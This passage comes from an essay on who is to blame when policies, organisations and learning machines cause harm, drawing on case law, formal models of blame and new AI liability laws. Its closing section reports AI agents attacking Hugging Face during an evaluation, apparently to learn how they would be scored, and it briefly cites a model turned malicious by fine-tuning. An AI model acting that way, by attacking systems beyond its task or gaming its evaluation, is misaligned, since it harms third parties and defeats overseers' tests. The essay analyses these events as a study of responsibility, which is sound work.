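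The Court explained that a failure to train is a policy only if it reflects a "deliberate" or "conscious" choice. The justices therefore still required a choice, but one made by the city's policymakers and not by the officer on duty. They allowed juries to infer that choice from how obvious the need for training was. On that approach, it is no defense that a policymaker never thought about something that anyone in her job would have had to think about.

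### A company's culture

Australian prosecutors can use an organisation's practices to prove a guilty state of mind. They must prove separately that a company did the prohibited act and that it was at fault. As Legal 500's *Australia White Collar* (2025) explains, section 12.2 of the Criminal Code covers the act and treats what agents do within their actual or apparent authority as the company's conduct. Section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness. A company has the required fault if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence.

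The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* lists four ways to prove this. The first two depend on what the board or a senior manager did or allowed. Prosecutors can also show that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Money Management reports that "culture" here includes attitudes, policies, rules, courses of conduct and practices, so it covers most forms a standing policy could take in an organisation.

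Suppose recklessly disabling a patient alarm were an offence, and the nurses at a private hospital did it every night. Prosecutors might find that managers complained whenever a nurse left her desk, and that nobody asked about missed alarms. They could then argue that the hospital's culture led to the offence, even if every director would have been horrified to hear of it.

The fourth route goes furthest, because it treats the absence of a good culture as permission. That absence looks more like carelessness than recklessness, so convicting a company of the more serious fault may seem unfair. A defender can reply that a company has no mind apart from its procedures and practices, as French's account of corporate agency suggests, so prosecutors can look for fault only there. This reply is reasonable when the gap in the culture is large and lasting, but much less so when one department briefly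 stopped following the rules.

A bad corporate culture is not a crime by itself. Bright Law's *Cole Inquiry and AWB* calls the belief that it is a common misunderstanding, since section 12.3 only supplies the fault for an offence that prosecutors must still prove in the usual way. They therefore can't blame a company for its attitude in a year when it broke no law, as Adams would blame an indifferent nurse.

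The provisions have also been hard to use. According to Mondaq's *Elements of a criminal offence*, it can still be extremely difficult to attribute a mental element to a company under the Code. The government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) to review the whole regime, citing its complexity and the challenges of attributing liability. Parliament has since taken a simpler approach to foreign bribery. Best Lawyers reports that it has been an offence since September 2024 for a company to fail to prevent an associate from bribing a foreign official. Prosecutors no longer have to use the company's culture to prove a guilty mind, but the company has a defence if it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery.

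### Matthias's responsibility gap

In both countries, lawyers can question people who worked within the practice and could have changed it. A learned policy may have had nobody in that position. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), which the later literature on AI treats as its starting point. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires that she can predict how it will behave.
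2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. If the operator follows the manual and the machine still injures someone, we blame the manufacturer. If he ignores the manual, we blame him.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour in response to what happens to it.
4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, and neither has enough control.
5. So we must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

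A *responsibility gap* occurs when it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias thought this gap would grow as people handed more decisions to learning machines.

His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after their makers sell them. The alarm program stopped learning before the hospital installed it, so its makers could have examined the policy it would use. They could not have predicted what it would do on the night of the accident, partly because it chooses at random. But the nurse could not have predicted which alarm would be real either, and that did not excuse her habit. Step 1 is therefore too strong if it requires people to predict each act. Knowing in general what the policy will tend to do may be enough.

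### What the makers chose

Critics of Matthias reply that the makers of a learning machine choose its training goals, its tests and where people may use it. This reply is very strong in the alarm case. The engineers set the penalty for silencing a real alarm at 100, though any figure above 399 would have taught the program to check. If they had played it 100 recordings of typical real alarms, it would have silenced about 98 of them. The engineers chose the conditions that produced the policy and could easily have discovered what it was like, even though they did not choose the policy itself.

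They could also have limited the program without predicting its behavior. Cano Córdoba develops *shields*, separate components that override a system's unsafe actions, and has tested them on simulated cars as a way to prevent collisions. A shield for the alarm program could send someone to the bed whenever the alarm sounded twice within a minute, whatever probabilities the program had learned.

The reply is weaker when the errors are rare. Suppose a better program silences only one unusual kind of real alarm, which makes up 1 in 10,000 alarms. If the engineers test it on 4,000 alarms, there is a 67 per cent chance that the test includes none of this kind. If hospitals then use the program for 10 million alarms a year, it will silence about 1,000 real ones. We can't blame the engineers for not knowing about this error. But they could have worked out that a program might pass a test of that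 size and still make an error this rare, so they are responsible for deciding that the remaining risk was acceptable.

It is weaker still when the makers could not have foreseen even the kind of harm. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. A developer who had trained a model this way a few years earlier, to build a tool for studying security flaws, would have had little reason to expect this. She could have foreseen that something might go wrong, but that is as vague as Jeff's knowledge that he would one day offend somebody. Once the result was public, developers had a warning. This part of the gap shrinks as researchers learn more about training, though a new training method may widen it again.

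The makers' choices also explain less of the system's behavior once other people have changed it. If the hospital retrains the program on its own records or moves it to a children's ward, the company can fairly say that it never chose the resulting goal or approved the new use.

Releasing a program whose behaviour nobody can predict may be the best policy available if it misses one patient a year on a ward where nurses missed ten. Critics sometimes respond to all these difficulties by saying that nobody should release such a machine, but that could leave more patients missed. If the program is released, the family of the one patient it misses may find that nobody is to blame. The nurse's colleague, who goes only to repeated alarms, is in the same position when his policy makes him miss someone. People could cause harm without being at fault long before there were learning machines. The family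 may still have a good claim to compensation, which does not have to depend on blame.

### A degree of blame

These cases differ in how much the makers could have reduced the risk and how much it would have cost them. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, combines the two in a formula. To find how blameworthy an act is for a bad outcome, we compare it with an alternative:

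blame = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome is with the act than with the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than the act, or zero if it would have cost no more. N is larger than the cost of any alternative and sets how much weight costs receive. We repeat the calculation for each alternative and take the highest result.

How much we blame someone depends partly on what they would have had to give up to act differently. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. By doing nothing, he raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we do not blame him much because the alternative was his own death.

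For one press of the button by the nurse, the bad outcome is that she ignores a patient in trouble. Checking would have lowered the chance of this from 1 in 400 to zero, so δ is 0.0025. A visit takes only 30 seconds, so the discount for effort barely changes the result, which is about 0.0025.

To judge her policy over a year, we can take the outcome to be that she ignores at least one such patient. This was almost certain, so δ is about 1. Checking every alarm would have taken 33 hours. If we measure in hours and set N at 100, her degree of blame is 1 × (100 − 33)/100, or about 0.67. She is therefore far more to blame for the policy than for the press, although the press is the act that harmed the patient.

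The policy's result depends heavily on N. The figures below assume that the nurse and her colleague had only three options: silencing every alarm, going only to repeated alarms, or going to all of them.

| Conduct | N = 40 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One press | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Silence every alarm for a year | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Go only if it sounds again | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

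Checking every alarm would take 33 hours, which is nearly the most we could ask of anyone when N is 40, so comparing the nurse's policy with that one gives her only about 0.17. The table shows 0.35 because her colleague's policy would have taken her under two hours and still saved most of the patients. The time needed to check every alarm doesn't excuse her for passing up an improvement that needed so little.

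Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rightly call the weight given to cost "somewhat subjective". Setting N at 40 or 1,000 means deciding how much of a nurse's time a patient's safety is worth, which is a moral question. Whose costs to include is another moral question. Suppose the engineers could have found the fault in the alarm program with five hours of testing. If we count only those hours and N is 100, their degree of blame is about 0.95. If we also count the 33 hours of nursing time required by a program that always checks, it falls to about 0.62.

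We also have to judge which probabilities to use. A doctor may honestly believe that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that we should then use the probability he would have accepted if he had read them. Likewise, we should judge the engineers by what they would have learned from a reasonable test. This closes much of Matthias's gap, but it assumes that we already know which tests were reasonable.

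The formula has another weakness for long-running policies. It measures only whether at least one patient was ignored, so a nurse who ignores 10 patients a year scores almost the same as one who ignores 50. We could count the ignored patients instead, but the result would no longer be a degree between 0 and 1.

A high score also doesn't mean that a person intended the harm. Under the same paper's definition, a person intends an outcome, roughly, if she would have acted differently had her act made no difference to it. The nurse would have pressed the button even if no patient's care had depended on it, so she did not intend to neglect anyone. The test for whether she intended the press itself is whether it was at least as good as the alternatives, given what she cared about. This test fits people who weigh their options, but applied to a habit, it could count a press she never noticed as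 intended, merely because she cared more about a quiet ward than about the risk.

### When several people share a policy

The formula gives strange results when many people contribute to one harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each had good reason to think the others would overfish anyway, his own restraint would probably have changed nothing, so each receives very little blame. If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, the group receives nearly all the blame, because together they could have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. A ward where everyone silences alarms raises the same difficulty, and the legal rules on custom and culture avoid it by holding the organisation liable.

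Two papers from 2025 look instead for individuals who are responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call a person responsible for an outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. They give the example of US clemency decisions, where many states require both a board and the governor to support a prisoner's petition to stop his execution. Suppose the board refuses, and he later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, since the governor might have refused too, and the governor could not have overruled the board. So neither is responsible in this sense, which leaves a responsibility gap.

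Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, fill the responsibility gap by asking who could have prevented it. If the board had supported the petition, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for his death. The board is therefore *second-order responsible*, meaning it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the death. Sometimes we may have to ask the same question about a second-order gap, and so on. But Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents act once each, in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did, someone is responsible at order *n* or lower.

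Suppose a company sells a hospital an alarm program, and the hospital then decides whether to keep a backup alarm. A patient is harmed if the program is faulty, because it also controls the backup, or if the hospital removes the backup. The company sells a faulty program. It could not have guaranteed the patient's safety, since the hospital might have removed the backup anyway, and by the time the hospital made its decision, the hospital could not prevent the harm. But the company is second-order responsible, because if it had sold a sound program, the hospital would have been responsible for any harm. If the hospital could have refused to install the program, it could have guaranteed the patient's safety and is responsible in the ordinary sense.

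The theorem requires conditions that real suppliers often don't meet. Companies update programs after hospitals install them, and hospitals rarely know how a company trained its product. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking whether an arrangement leaves a gap is computationally hard, and that it becomes harder with each further order of responsibility. Giving one person complete control of a ward would remove the gap, but few hospitals would want to do that.

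Being responsible under their definition is also different from being to blame. One of the two had an uncle who braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car. Their definition makes the uncle responsible for the collision, because he could have driven on, but not the lorry driver, who by then could not have stopped. Most of us would want to know how closely the lorry driver usually followed other cars. If he left too little room, he is at fault for something he did before the light changed, probably without thinking about it. A model that covers only the moment before a harm can easily leave out the standing policy that matters most.

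Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, offers a simpler rule. He starts from the principle that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another, and concludes that responsibility lies downstream, with whoever accepts and uses what someone else supplies. A language model only generates a proposed action. The program around it controls whether that action is carried out, and the program's owner is ultimately responsible. If tracing responsibility to a person becomes impractical, Burgess thinks we could extend it to AI agents, which people might come to treat first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals.

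Burgess's rule is a reasonable place to start, but it is too demanding for people who can't inspect what they buy. He says that users take on the risk of a tool when they accept its terms, and admits that they often do so "with only half a thought". Such hasty acceptance is a weak basis for blaming a hospital for everything the tool later does. He also allows that blame can shift to anyone, upstream or downstream, who operated an agent under a negligent policy. This exception seems better than the rule because it depends on what each party could reasonably have known and done.

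### What the law now requires

Jiang and Naumov suggest in passing that responsibility for what artificial agents do should for now pass to their owners and manufacturers. Legislators have been moving in that direction. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

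Under AB 316, the person suing these defendants still has to prove a case, for example in negligence, and the defendants may still produce evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The company that trained the alarm program could not use "The program did it, not us" as a defence, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. A court would then have to consider how well the company had tested the program. California has rejected Matthias's conclusion as a complete defence but lets defendants use the facts he relied on as evidence.

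The European Union has gone further for injured consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Even a manufacturer that was not at fault is liable for harm from a defective product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

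A patient can hardly examine a learned policy, so courts may order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A program that silences 98 per cent of typical real alarms would be an easy case, but one that fails on 1 alarm in 10,000 would be harder because people may not be entitled to expect perfection.

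Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles the responsibility gap. They can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a manufacturer that neglected published research can't use its own ignorance as a defence. A hospital that substantially modifies the program may count as its manufacturer. Otherwise, a claim against the hospital depends mainly on national law, which often requires proof of fault.

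The two reasons for this kind of liability are close to those that the *Monell* Court found insufficient for cities. The liability gives manufacturers an incentive to make their products safer, and it spreads the cost of accidents. Neither reason requires that anyone chose the policy or deserves blame for it. The family may therefore receive full compensation and still feel that nobody has answered for what happened.

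### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules.

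OpenAI treated the agents' conduct as its own problem to investigate and prevent, which is one way of taking responsibility and more than Matthias's argument would lead us to expect. But identifying the agents as its own does not settle whether anyone at OpenAI was at fault for how it trained, tested or confined them. OpenAI could be at fault even if nobody chose the attack. As in *Canton*, we would ask how obvious the danger was and whether better precautions would have prevented the harm.

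In the same month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an evaluation had joined the attack. If these agents ran on the same model, this looks more like a disposition than one copy's unlucky random choice. But the agents were exchanging messages and could influence one another, so this is weaker evidence than 700 independent cases would be.

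METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, so it could have given them this aim. But the aim might also have come from the evaluation's instructions or from other agents' messages, so it is not enough to show that training caused the attack. To show that, researchers would need to put versions of the model from before and after a particular stage of training in the same situation and see whether only the later ones attacked. OpenAI's pause in training does not show that training was the cause either, since a company might pause to gain time for better containment.

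If Hugging Face sued under California law, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents had acted autonomously, but the dispute over foreseeability would remain. The new European directive would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. The case is simpler than the hospital's in one respect, because OpenAI was responsible for both the agents and the model behind them and so could not blame a supplier or a customer.
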